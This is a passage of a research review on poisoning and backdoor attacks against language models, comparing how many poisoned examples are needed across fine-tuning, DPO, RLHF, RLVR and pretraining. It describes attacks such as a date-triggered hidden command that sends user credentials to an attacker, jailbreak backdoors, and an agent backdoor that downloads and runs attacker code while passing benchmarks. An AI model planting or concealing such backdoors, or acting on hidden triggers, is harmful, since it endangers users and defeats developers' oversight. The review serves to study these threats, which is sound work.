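Many developers lower the learning rate as training goes on, which weakens poison that comes late. Suppose that 100 poisoned samples and their 100 refusals come last in a dataset of 10,000, while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. They occupy the final 2% of training, where the learning rate averages 1% of its starting value, compared with 50% for shuffled samples. When the researchers used such a schedule, poison at the end failed, while shuffled poison worked about as well as it had at a constant rate. An attacker rarely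 controls the order of the data, and Souly and colleagues consider evenly spread poison, the case in which the count rule holds best, more plausible.

### A hidden command needs far more

*SilentCall* tests whether the number of poisoned examples decides an attack's success against an agent, a model that acts by issuing commands to software. The attacker publishes the finished model and so controls all of the training data, which makes the count less important as a measure of how much poison someone could insert undetected. But the researchers varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately, which few others have done.

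The researchers started from software-engineering conversations and made two copies of each. They changed only the stated date in the clean copy. They gave the poisoned copy a later date, which served as the trigger, and added a command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. The assistant's written replies were identical in both, so the model learned to issue the command without mentioning it.

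The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the ASR reached 90%.

The model never learned the behavior from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. The behavior became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, which is only 24% of the total with the largest clean set. When the researchers grouped the runs by the share of poisoned data instead of the number of poisoned examples, they found no steady trend.

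This supports the count rule, but only over a narrow range. The amount of clean data varied by a factor of four, and with 750 poisoned examples the ratio of clean to poisoned data never went much above four to one. In the largest GPT-3.5-turbo runs, the ratio was above 1,000 to one. *SilentCall* concludes that a bigger clean corpus gives no protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples. That may be true, but its runs can't show it for datasets as large as those companies use.

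Near the threshold, the outcome depended partly on the random seed. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their seed ended with almost the same training loss (the error that training tries to reduce), but their ASRs ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The threshold is therefore better understood as a range over which an attack becomes likely, and a single run per setting can mislead.

The number of poisoned examples determined whether a model learned the behaviour, but the balance of poisoned to clean examples determined whether the behaviour stayed tied to the trigger. Among the models where the attack succeeded, 31 of the 36 with no more poisoned than clean examples issued the hidden command on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of the 27 with more poisoned than clean examples. When an attacker contributes only a little data to somebody else's training set,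 clean examples will nearly always outnumber poisoned ones.

| Experiment | Target behaviour | Data varied | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | complying with harmful requests | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | about 30 to 34 for 80% ASR (fitted equation) |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | answering in German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 for 80% ASR |
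| *SilentCall*, Qwen3-4B | issuing a hidden command | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | at least 750, commonly 1,000, for 90% ASR |

The last number is more than ten times the others, and the gap is larger than it looks because Qwen3-4B went through its data twice. One possible reason is that Llama and GPT-3.5-turbo had to do something they could already do, such as write German, whereas Qwen3-4B had to produce one exact command next to the correct one. Another is that Qwen3-4B's trigger was harder to tell apart from clean data. An odd phrase is absent from clean data, but every clean conversation in *SilentCall* also stated a date, so the model had to learn to respond only when the date was late enough.

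The experiments also used different models and training settings, and changing the learning rate alone changed the number of poisoned examples needed by a factor of 4.5 in GPT-3.5-turbo. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned data. The hidden command result is consistent with their requiring more, but doesn't establish it.

### When clean data strengthens the backdoor

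When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models, extra clean data barely affected the attack if the poison was shuffled in with it, but weakened the attack if all the poison came at the beginning or end of training. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data strengthened a backdoor in some settings. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

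In the number-list experiment described earlier, the model learned to answer one named user in German only when its training data included clean lists as well as poisoned ones. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists with no clean ones produced at most 4% German answers. The researchers also held the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when none or all of them were, so the poisoned lists would have seemed harmless if tested alone.

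Number lists are an unusual poison because they contain no German, but the effect also appeared with data whose content was at least related to the target behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird, all from one named user and all answered with long-outdated American bird names. When that user later asked general questions, the model answered like somebody from the 19th century 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 clean requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, raised this to 71.9%.

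The models still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, but that minimum depended on the clean data. In Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, the same mixture gave a rate of 77.3%, which fell to 7.7% when the researchers used 100 poisoned examples instead of 600 and kept the total the same. With the number lists and 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B began to learn at about 500 poisoned examples.

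#### Which clean data does this?

For the poisoning to work, the clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instruction data, the German answers disappeared. When they replaced half the lists, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6% to either 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on where the responses in the instruction data came from.

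In another experiment, the poison consisted of answers that gamed the way a task was scored. They appeared under a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that told the model only to pass the grading, and this prompt acted as the trigger. After training on the poison alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as hostile or harmful ones, 6.7% of the time when the prompt was present. With four clean examples for each poisoned one, the rate was 15.7% if the clean examples were the same kind of task, 9.7% if they were general instructions, and 6.0% if they were school mathematics.

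The trigger mattered as much as the contrast. In each of nine variants of the number-list experiment, removing the user names from all the examples reduced the rate of German answers to zero, even where it had exceeded 90%.

#### The regression model, worked through

The full version of the researchers' regression model shows how this could happen. It gives the fraction L of the trained trait that the model should show when the trigger is present:

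L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The factor q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same task without the trigger). The constants a and c represent training's tendency to keep the model close to the original. They act as counts of extra examples without the trait: a examples of the task and c examples of the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that the trait is harder to link to a user name than to the task, because the name is a small part of the prompt, so c is much larger than a. For illustration, they set a = 50 and c = 1,500.

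With 5,000 poisoned examples, c/n_p is 0.3. Without clean data the last term is 1,500/50 = 30, so L = 1/31.3, or about 3%. Linking the trait to the task fits the poisoned data as well as linking it to the name, and is easier, so the model ignores the name. Adding 10,000 clean examples of the same task cuts the last term to about 0.15 and raises L to 69%, because linking the trait to the task no longer fits the data. With 100,000 clean examples L is 76%, and adding more can't raise it above 1/1.3, or 77%.

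As in the stripped-down version, that ceiling depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With 500 it would be 25%.

The same formula can also fit the results of Souly and colleagues. In their harmful-request runs, the additional data was unrelated to the poison, so q is near zero and adding data changes nothing. In the German runs, the additional data was of the same kind as the poison, but the rise the formula predicts can be small. An odd phrase followed by an openly German answer is presumably much easier to learn than a faint pattern in number lists, which corresponds to a smaller c. With c = 15, a = 0.5 and 70 poisoned examples, L is 81% in a dataset of 1,000 and 82% in one of 100,000, because even the smaller dataset contains enough contrast for the model to learn from. These constants are invented for illustration, and L isn't exactly an ASR, but they show that flat and rising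 results need not conflict.

The formula has known failures. Without clean data, it caps L at about 3%, however much poison there is, yet Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists alone. The formula also leaves out the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. When the researchers trained on the number lists with a simpler optimiser than usual, the trigger never produced German. Clarke and colleagues present their model as a simplified hypothesis. Apart from the regression and a small image classifier, their evidence comes from two small open models, fine-tuned almost entirely with LoRA.

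Their experiments also found ordinary dilution when the poisoned share was very low. Adding more clean lists then reduced the rate of German answers, starting once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example, as they would if a few poisoned examples were scattered through a large dataset. The more direct backdoors of Souly and colleagues still worked at that density. In the largest language-switching runs, GPT-3.5-turbo trained on one example at a time, and fewer than one step in a thousand used a poisoned example, but the model still learned to switch to German.

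## Does it hold for preference data and reinforcement learning?

In instruction tuning, the attacker supplies the answer and the model learns to copy it. In later stages, the poison affects the model's behaviour less directly. In RLHF, it acts through the reward model. In RLVR, the model's own attempts have to include the target behaviour before a reward can strengthen it. A small amount of poison could fail at either step.

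### From the reward model to the final model

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) used RLHF to plant a jailbreak backdoor in Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Their data was a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, in which people had judged which of two responses was less harmful. In some comparisons, they added a trigger to the prompt and reversed the judgement.

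After training on clean data, the reward model agreed with the human judgement about 75% of the time. With just 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, its agreement on prompts with the trigger fell to between 40% and 44%, so it usually scored the more harmful response higher. About 1,700 poisoned comparisons (4%) reduced agreement to around 30%, and adding more made little difference. On prompts without the trigger, the reward model stayed accurate even at a poison rate of 10%. Both model sizes gave similar results.

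The final chat model was much harder to compromise than the reward model. For the backdoor to survive both stages of RLHF, Rando and Tramèr had to poison around 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100, which is ten times as many as were needed for the reward model.

They give two reasons why more poison helps the attack here. First, it makes the reward model more confident in its wrong scores. Second, they assume that developers reuse the same prompts for reinforcement learning, so more poison also means more triggered prompts at that stage. The main model then has more chances to generate a harmful response and get a high score for it.

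The role of confidence follows from how RLHF usually works. Developers penalise the main model for moving too far from the model they started with. If μ(y) is the starting model's probability of giving response y, r(y) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best the main model can do is to give each response a probability proportional to

μ(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose the starting model is 1,000 times more likely to refuse a request than to comply. To make the two equally likely, the reward for complying has to exceed the reward for refusing by β × ln(1,000), or about 6.9β. The accuracy figures count a reward model as fooled even if it scores the harmful response only slightly higher, but such a small difference would hardly change what the main model does.

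Rando and Tramèr varied the amount of poison by relabelling more or less of one fixed dataset, so the count and the rate always changed together. Their results fit a required rate of 5% just as well as a required count of 2,100, and the 212 comparisons therefore can't be treated as a fixed count like the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments. The figure of 2,100 also doesn't hold for RLHF in general, because fewer poisoned comparisons were enough when the researchers trained for more passes through the data or limited the backdoor to one harmful topic.

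### Learning a preference without acting on it

A model trained with DPO can learn the poisoned preference and still rarely show the target behaviour, even though the attacker has no reward model to corrupt first. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports results for a Pythia model and a Qwen model trained with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. Before training, the Pythia model gave the attacker's preferred response the higher probability in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs, and the Qwen model in 1.3%. Training raised these figures to 98.7% and 99.6%, but the attack success rate on new prompts was only 30% for Pythia and 7% for Qwen.

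One explanation that *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* offers is that DPO trains on the difference between two responses. For a pair with preferred response y₊ and rejected response y₋, it minimises

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y₊) / π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋) / π₀(y₋)) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability before DPO, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the preferred response ten times less likely and the rejected one a million times less likely. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.27, so by DPO's measure the model has improved, although it is now less likely to give the response that the attacker wanted. Instruction tuning can't go wrong for the attacker in this way, because it raises the probability of the poisoned answer directly.

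The effect of a given amount of poison also varies widely between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 models to mention a particular company, politician or political topic when the trigger was present. They poisoned 3% of the full Anthropic preference dataset, which is at least 1,275 pairs, since the harmlessness comparisons that Rando and Tramèr used are only one part of it. They measured success by how much more often the poisoned model mentioned the target than a model trained on clean data did.

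Averaged over four targets, the increase was 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B and 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Size doesn't explain the difference. In the Llama 2 family, the increase was 67 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 12 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, it was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. Even within one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was 47 points for one political target and less than 1 for another.

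Every model had the same poison count, poison rate and amount of clean data, but the results ranged from almost no effect to near-complete success. So whatever effect clean data has, the number of poisoned examples that works on one model is a poor guide to the number another would need.

Fu and colleagues also found a log-linear relationship between the attack's effect and the poison rate. In a dataset of fixed size, the number of poisoned examples is proportional to the rate, so the effect would have a log-linear relationship with that number too.

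#### Has anyone kept the count fixed?

According to Souly and colleagues, earlier studies, including Rando and Tramèr's work and *PoisonBench*, never varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The later preference studies described here don't vary it either.

Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, for example, define the attacker's budget as a share of the clean data. This allows for more poisoned pairs in a larger dataset, but doesn't test whether the attacker would need them. Their attack is relevant for another reason. Its trigger is an angry tone in a request with violent intent, and the researchers tested the backdoor on angry phrases that weren't in the training data. (They put poison in the instruction-tuning data as well as the preference data.)

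Ordinary users are sometimes angry, so a larger clean dataset could include more angry, violent requests for which people preferred a refusal. Each of these would contradict the backdoor, whereas ordinary text never contradicts a backdoor triggered by an invented phrase. If the number of poisoned examples determines success because clean data doesn't contradict the backdoor, the fixed-count rule is most likely to fail for natural triggers such as anger, but nobody appears to have tested this.

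*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who can only reverse labels in an existing dataset. Count and rate are even harder to compare cleanly in this setting, because each reversed label adds a poisoned judgement and removes a correct one.

### Changing everything or changing one trigger

There is no fixed-count experiment on this, but theory suggests that clean preference data matters a great deal if the attacker wants to change the model's behaviour on every prompt.

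Take a reward model with a single adjustable number, its preference for harmless responses. Suppose each clean comparison is between a harmful response and a harmless one, and people choose the harmless one 95% of the time. Training on M such comparisons sets the preference to the log of the odds, ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9. To reverse it, the attacker has to outvote the clean data with N poisoned comparisons:

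0.05M + N > 0.95M, so N > 0.9M

With 10,000 clean comparisons, the attacker needs more than 9,000 poisoned ones. With a million, the number is more than 900,000.

Now give the reward model a second adjustable number, b, which counts in favour of the harmful response only when the trigger is present. No clean comparison contains the trigger, so the clean data doesn't pull on b at all. The only thing holding b back is the penalty on large weights, (λ/2)b². If the attacker wants triggered prompts to favour the harmful response by a margin m, then b has to equal 2.9 + m. Training settles at that value when the pull of the poisoned comparisons balances the pull of the penalty:

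N / (1 + eᵐ) = λ(2.9 + m)

With λ = 10 and m = 1, N is about 150 whether the clean dataset has 10,000 comparisons or a million, because more clean data only confirms the 2.9 figure. As with the earlier regression model, this holds only if the penalty stays fixed as the data grows.

The available theorems concern the attacker who wants to change everything. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, ask how many comparisons an attacker must add to make a model adopt a chosen policy, meaning a complete set of response probabilities for all prompts. They assume simple mathematical models and an attacker who knows everything about the training and can construct any comparison. For RLHF with the usual penalty, and with one response per prompt, they prove that an attack exists with

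N ≤ (λ‖ω‖² + 2M‖ω‖) / 0.278

rounded up. Here ω is the list of reward weights that would produce the target policy, and ‖ω‖ is its length. The constant 0.278 is the maximum of x / (1 + eˣ), and it limits how much any one poisoned comparison can contribute. If ‖ω‖ is 1, the bound is about seven poisoned comparisons for each clean one. The bounds for DPO and for RLHF without the penalty also grow in proportion to M.

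These are upper bounds, however. They give a number that is always enough, and an attacker might succeed with far fewer. To show that the attacker really needs more poison when there is more clean data, one would need a lower bound that grows with M. The lower bound that Nika and colleagues prove for DPO goes the other way. Ignoring rounding again, it is

N ≥ (λ / 0.278) × (‖θ − θ₀‖ − √ε)² − M

where ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the distance between the parameters of the target policy and those of the starting policy, and ε is a tolerance. With λ = 10, a distance of 10 and a negligible tolerance, the bound is about 3,600 − M, which is no restriction at all once there are more than 3,600 clean comparisons.

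The bound falls because it has to cover cases where the clean data already favours the attacker's policy. In the extreme case, the attacker doesn't have to add anything. So the theorems don't prove that the number of poisoned examples required always grows with the clean data. It grows in the voting example because the clean comparisons consistently oppose the attacker, as one would also expect in a safety dataset when the attacker wants harmful answers everywhere. Nika and colleagues don't consider triggers, so their proportional bounds aren't evidence against a fixed count for backdoors.

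### Rewarding what the model already sometimes does

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the RLVR method described earlier, is essentially robust to preference poisoning because its reward is rule-based and uses no outside preference labels. The argument is right about labels, but it doesn't cover the training problems, which someone still has to supply.

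Guo and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor by adding 200 poisoned problems, designed so that a model could earn the verifier's reward by complying with a harmful request but not by refusing it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in RLVR, lists four sources: wrong reference answers, faulty extraction of the model's answer, faults in the verifier, and access that lets the model tamper with the verifier. Guo and colleagues' attack needs none of these, because the reference answers are correct and the verifier works as its developers intended.

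The attack works because GRPO applies one advantage to every token in an attempt, as *Hail to the Thief* (2025) explains. If an attempt contains both a correct solution and harmful text, training makes both more likely. *Hail to the Thief* shows this in a different setting, where several parties train a model together and the attacker can submit finished attempts. Someone who poisons only the problems can't submit attempts, and has to wait for the model to produce the harmful text.

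How often the model produces the target behaviour at the start of training should therefore affect how much poison is needed. Guo and colleagues trained for five passes through the data with eight attempts per problem, so 200 poisoned problems produced 1,000 groups of attempts. If the model produces the target behaviour in 1% of attempts, the chance that a group contains at least one example is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, so around 77 of the 1,000 groups should contain an example to reinforce. If the starting rate is 0.01%, the expected number is less than one.

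*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) makes the same distinction for wrong reference answers in RLVR. It calls a wrong answer "active" if the model can produce it in its own attempts, and "inactive" if it can't.

Jailbreak backdoors have an advantage here, because safety training makes harmful answers rare without eliminating them. Before any poisoning, the models in the experiment gave at least one harmful answer in eight responses to 9% to 25% of harmful requests containing the trigger. A behaviour that a model almost never shows, such as answering an English question in German, could take far more than 200 problems to teach. Guo and colleagues did not test such a behaviour, and they acknowledge that their method is limited to general jailbreak backdoors.

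### How far does "regardless of dataset size" go?

Guo and colleagues claim that 200 poisoned problems are enough "regardless of the dataset size". They tested five open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters (three Qwen2.5 models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B). They trained each model on mathematics, code and science problems, using the poisoned problems alone, the clean problems alone, and both together. The rates below are averages over the five models, and an attack again counts as a success if any of eight responses is harmful.

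| Task | Clean problems | Poison rate with both | ASR, clean only | ASR, poison only | ASR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8,000 | 2.4% | 15% | 69% | 71% |
| Code | 10,000 | 2.0% | 15% | 68% | 69% |
| Science | 13,000 | 1.5% | 15% | 66% | 67% |

Adding thousands of clean problems did not weaken the backdoor, as the last two columns show. Across all 15 combinations of model and task, ASR fell by at most 0.6 percentage points and rose by at most 3.8.

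The stated batch size is 256, so all 200 poisoned problems would fit into one batch. If Guo and colleagues used the same settings throughout, the poison-only runs had about five training steps, each using only poisoned problems, while the mixed mathematics runs had about 160 steps with around six poisoned problems in each. Equal success in such different runs would support the importance of the number of poisoned problems more strongly than Guo and colleagues suggest. It could also mean that the settings were not the same.

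The comparison between tasks is weaker evidence. Science had the most clean problems and the lowest ASR in all five models, but most of the gap between science and mathematics comes from the task rather than from dilution, because the poison-only runs have almost the same gap. The largest clean dataset is also only 1.6 times the size of the smallest. If success depended on the poison rate, science would need 325 poisoned problems where mathematics needed 200, and that difference is too small to detect without knowing how steeply success rises with the number of poisoned problems.

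Guo and colleagues also ran a direct test with different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. They present the results as a heatmap and describe attack success as "largely similar" when the amount of poison is fixed. Their experiments support the narrower claim that up to 13,000 clean problems do little to dilute the effect of 200 poisoned ones. The fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues varied the dataset size by a factor of 100, a far wider range than any in the RLVR results.

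The rule might plausibly extend further. GRPO compares each attempt only with others at the same problem, so a poisoned problem gives the same signal however many clean ones there are. Guo and colleagues also point to reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting, which would keep the clean steps between poisoned ones from undoing the effect.

#### What the number 200 depends on

The researchers selected the 200 poisoned problems carefully. When they left out either of two selection steps, the attack became much weaker, even with the same number of poisoned problems. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 64.5% to 47.8% without one step and to 32.8% without the other. The quality of the poisoned problems therefore mattered at least as much as any effect of clean data shown in the experiments.

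Larger models were somewhat more resistant. With mathematics problems, the ASR was 74% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 67% for the 7-billion and 64% for the 14-billion, and the order was the same for the other two tasks. Souly and colleagues suggest the opposite for pretraining, where larger models may need less poison. Three models from one family are too few to establish a trend. The attack also worked on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to reason at length, where the ASR rose from 22.5% to 84.2% with mathematics problems.

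An attack counts as successful if even one of eight responses is harmful, so an ASR between 60% and 76% could mean that as little as 11% to 16% of individual responses are harmful, if the responses are independent. The true share may be higher, because some requests are easier than others.

Guo and colleagues also compared training methods directly, though without any clean data. On Qwen2.5-3B, instruction tuning on 50 poisoned examples gave an ASR of 67%, about the same as the 69% from RLVR on 200 poisoned problems. RLHF, using Rando and Tramèr's method with 5% of the comparisons poisoned, was the least effective. This order is what one would expect if each step between the attacker's data and the model's behaviour makes poisoning harder. But the RLVR backdoor generalised better. On two tests unlike the training data, covering harmful agent behaviour and harmful code, it reached an ASR of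 82%, compared with 39% for instruction tuning on 200 examples.

#### Ordinary mistakes in the data

RLVR can tolerate many wrong reference answers that weren't designed to plant a backdoor. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes training on 2,048 problems after replacing some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, replacing up to 30% of the answers (about 610) left test performance close to normal. Qwen models tolerated 70% on mathematics and science, while some other combinations of model and task got worse at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion. Its experiments include a check that the supposedly wrong answers are wrong, since correct ones left in by accident would make training look more robust than it is.

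Even if RLVR is as tolerant of wrong answers as the first of these papers reports, that tolerance would give little protection against a backdoor. Scattered wrong answers compete with correct ones on the same kind of problem, but poisoned problems that carry a trigger have no such competition. A developer could therefore find that 600 wrong answers do no visible harm to a model that is still vulnerable to 200 poisoned problems.

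The RLVR result seems to come from a single paper so far, with no independent replication. Hu and colleagues also used GRPO, but they poisoned the pretraining data and then ran GRPO on clean problems. Their experiment tests whether a backdoor survives reinforcement learning, not whether reinforcement learning can plant one.

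## Do backdoors planted in pretraining survive clean post-training?

An attacker who can only publish web pages can poison the pretraining data, but not the data the developer later uses for instruction tuning and, usually, preference learning and reinforcement learning. A backdoor planted in pretraining therefore threatens users only if it still works after those stages.

### The first test

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test this, in 2024. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens. They then tuned the models on clean examples of helpful and harmless answers and trained them with DPO on the same datasets.

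The researchers tried four attacks, each in separate models. Three were backdoors meant to make the model output gibberish, repeat its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and aimed to make the model favour one product over a rival or get a simple fact wrong. They wrote all the poisoned documents as chats between a user and an assistant because they wanted the behaviour to carry over to a chat model. They assumed an attacker couldn't know the developer's chat template (the markup that separates the turns of a conversation), so they used templates from other models.

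The gibberish backdoor clearly survived. After both stages of post-training, the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and without it they were indistinguishable from clean models. The prompt-repeating backdoor also survived, and in models with more than 1 billion parameters it extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written attack did from a clean model. The planted preferences and false facts survived too.

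The jailbreak backdoor did not survive clean post-training. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models showed no consistent sign of giving more unsafe answers than clean ones.

These results don't show how much of each backdoor remained. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after post-training, compared with a clean model. Most of the behaviours were hard to measure before post-training, so for that stage they give only examples, with no attack success rate (ASR) to compare with the final one.

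The paper tests lower poison rates only for the gibberish attack. At 0.01%, the attack worked about as well as at 0.1%. At 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, it still had a clear effect after post-training. The paper doesn't claim a clear effect at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the poison rate from that of the amount of poison.

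#### Why the jailbreak failed

Safety training may have removed the jailbreak backdoor, or the models may never have properly learned it. In their 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues favour the first explanation, though they add that the models may not have been capable enough to answer a harmful request coherently. In the version published in 2025, they favour the second. They suggest that a model can't learn to chat coherently from so little poisoned data, and that jailbreaking takes more examples than the other attacks.

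The models' answers fit this second explanation better. With the trigger present, the post-trained models often produced incoherent text where a clean model replied normally. Some effect of the trigger had therefore survived safety training, though it was useless to an attacker who wanted harmful advice.

Later papers don't always report this failure. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on backdoors planted in fine-tuning, lists jailbreaking among the pretraining attacks that can survive instruction tuning and DPO. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors again in a single pretraining run, but it doesn't replicate the survival findings because it tested the model without any safety tuning.

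### Clean training that targets the behaviour

Souly and colleagues removed a pretraining backdoor almost completely with 2,000 clean examples. They had poisoned Pythia models to switch from English to German, with German standing in for harmful output. The clean examples taught the models to answer in English even when the question was in German, much as safety training teaches a model to respond harmlessly to a harmful request. This training, which they call simulated alignment, reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero, whether or not the models had first received ordinary instruction tuning on up to 52,000 examples.

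They did the same to two GPT-3.5-turbo models after planting the German backdoor during fine-tuning, with 90 poisoned examples for one model and 180 for the other. About 100 clean examples brought the attack success rate below 30%, though not to zero.

The test favours the defender because the clean training targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had chosen. Developers routinely train models to refuse harmful requests, so they target the behaviour behind jailbreak backdoors even when they don't suspect poisoning. They don't normally teach a chatbot to answer German questions in English, and they couldn't train specifically against a behaviour they hadn't thought of. The near-zero result is therefore decent evidence that safety training can weaken a jailbreak backdoor, but it is a poor guide to most other backdoors.

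It also doesn't apply to the main experiment, because Souly and colleagues did not post-train the models they had poisoned with 250 documents. They write in an appendix that their pretraining attacks don't persist through post-training, but this refers to the German backdoor and simulated alignment. Elsewhere they say they have not demonstrated any attack that survives realistic post-training.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite the 250-document attack paper, alongside Zhang's, as evidence that behaviours planted in pretraining survive instruction tuning and DPO. They are right about Zhang's gibberish backdoor but wrong about the 250-document attack.

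### An agent with a poisoned pretraining corpus

Hu and colleagues ran the most complete test so far. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. The target behaviour was to write a command that would download and run a program of the attacker's choosing.

Every stage of post-training was clean. Instruction tuning used about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about terminal commands and code. DPO used 9,369 pairs of responses to teach safety, and RLVR used 200 terminal tasks with checkable results. For the main experiments, which had a poison rate of 0.1%, the researchers trained each combination of model size, trigger and poison type three times with different random seeds.

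One of the two triggers tested was a string that never occurs in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it later in something the agent reads, such as a chat message or log file. The other was a kind of file path that occurs naturally on the targeted company's computers. A user there might type such a path in an ordinary request, so the attacker would not need to do anything after poisoning the pretraining data.

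#### One attempt or thirty-two

Hu and colleagues mainly report the any-of-32 success rate described earlier, which they call Pass@32. They also report Pass@1, the share of single responses that contain the attacker's command. If pᵢ is the chance that one response to prompt i contains the command, then for m prompts the expected values are

Pass@1 = (1/m) × Σ pᵢ

Pass@32 = (1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)³²]

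The table gives both measures after all of post-training, as averages over three seeds. The ranges show the lowest and highest seed.

| Type of poison | Trigger | Model | Pass@32 | Range | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the rule | natural | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| States the rule | natural | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| States the rule | natural | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
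| States the rule | rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| States the rule | rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
| States the rule | rare | 4 billion | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% | 1.8% |
| Demonstrates it | natural | 4 billion | 3.2% | 1.4–5.9% | 0.1% |
| Demonstrates it | rare | 4 billion | 0.0% | 0.0–0.1% | 0.0% |

The largest model gave the attacker's command in about half of its responses with the natural trigger, but in fewer than one in fifty with the rare trigger. The natural-trigger result is strong evidence that a backdoor from pretraining can survive a full post-training pipeline.

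The rare trigger also worked unevenly across prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per response, Pass@32 would be 1 − 0.982³², or about 44%. It was only 10.5%, so the successes came from a small group of prompts, where about 17% of responses contained the command. An attacker would therefore gain much less from repeating a random request 32 times than the single-response rate suggests, and much more from finding the right kind of request.

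The poison caused the behaviour, since clean models that went through the same training never produced the command, with or without a trigger. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks and terminal tasks, so a developer who ran only those tests would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

#### Instruction tuning brought the backdoor out

Before post-training, the rare trigger produced the command on 0.4% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model (all percentages here are Pass@32). Clean instruction tuning raised this to 13.1%. It was 13.8% after DPO and 10.5% after RLVR. For the natural trigger, the rate was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RLVR. The 30.2% is an average of three seeds, one at 85% and two below 5%.

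Hu and colleagues attribute the jump to the test's format. The prompts use the finished agent's chat template, which a base model has never seen. Once instruction tuning teaches the model that format, what it learned from the poisoned data starts to affect its answers.

This makes persistence hard to calculate. Dividing the final ASR by the ASR after pretraining would give more than 2,000% for the rare trigger, because the first measurement was too low. The ASR after instruction tuning is a better starting point, and by that measure about 80% of the rare-trigger backdoor and all of the natural-trigger one remained in the largest model. It is unknown how much of either backdoor instruction tuning removed. A developer who checked only the base model, using the agent's chat format, could easily miss the backdoor.

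The later training stages were also fairly light. According to the published settings, instruction tuning took about 11,000 steps, DPO about 220 steps at a learning rate 40 times lower, and RLVR about 60 batches of tasks. The DPO data was entirely about harmful requests, which have little to do with choosing the right terminal command.

Another reason to expect the backdoor to survive RLVR is that RLVR reinforces or penalises only behaviour that appears in the model's own attempts. The clean tasks didn't contain the trigger, and on a separate set of ordinary terminal prompts the poisoned models never produced the command at any stage of post-training. The verifier therefore had almost no bad attempts to penalise. A longer run might still weaken the backdoor by changing parameters that it shares with other behaviours, but 200 tasks are too few to test that well.

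#### Natural and rare triggers faced different prompts

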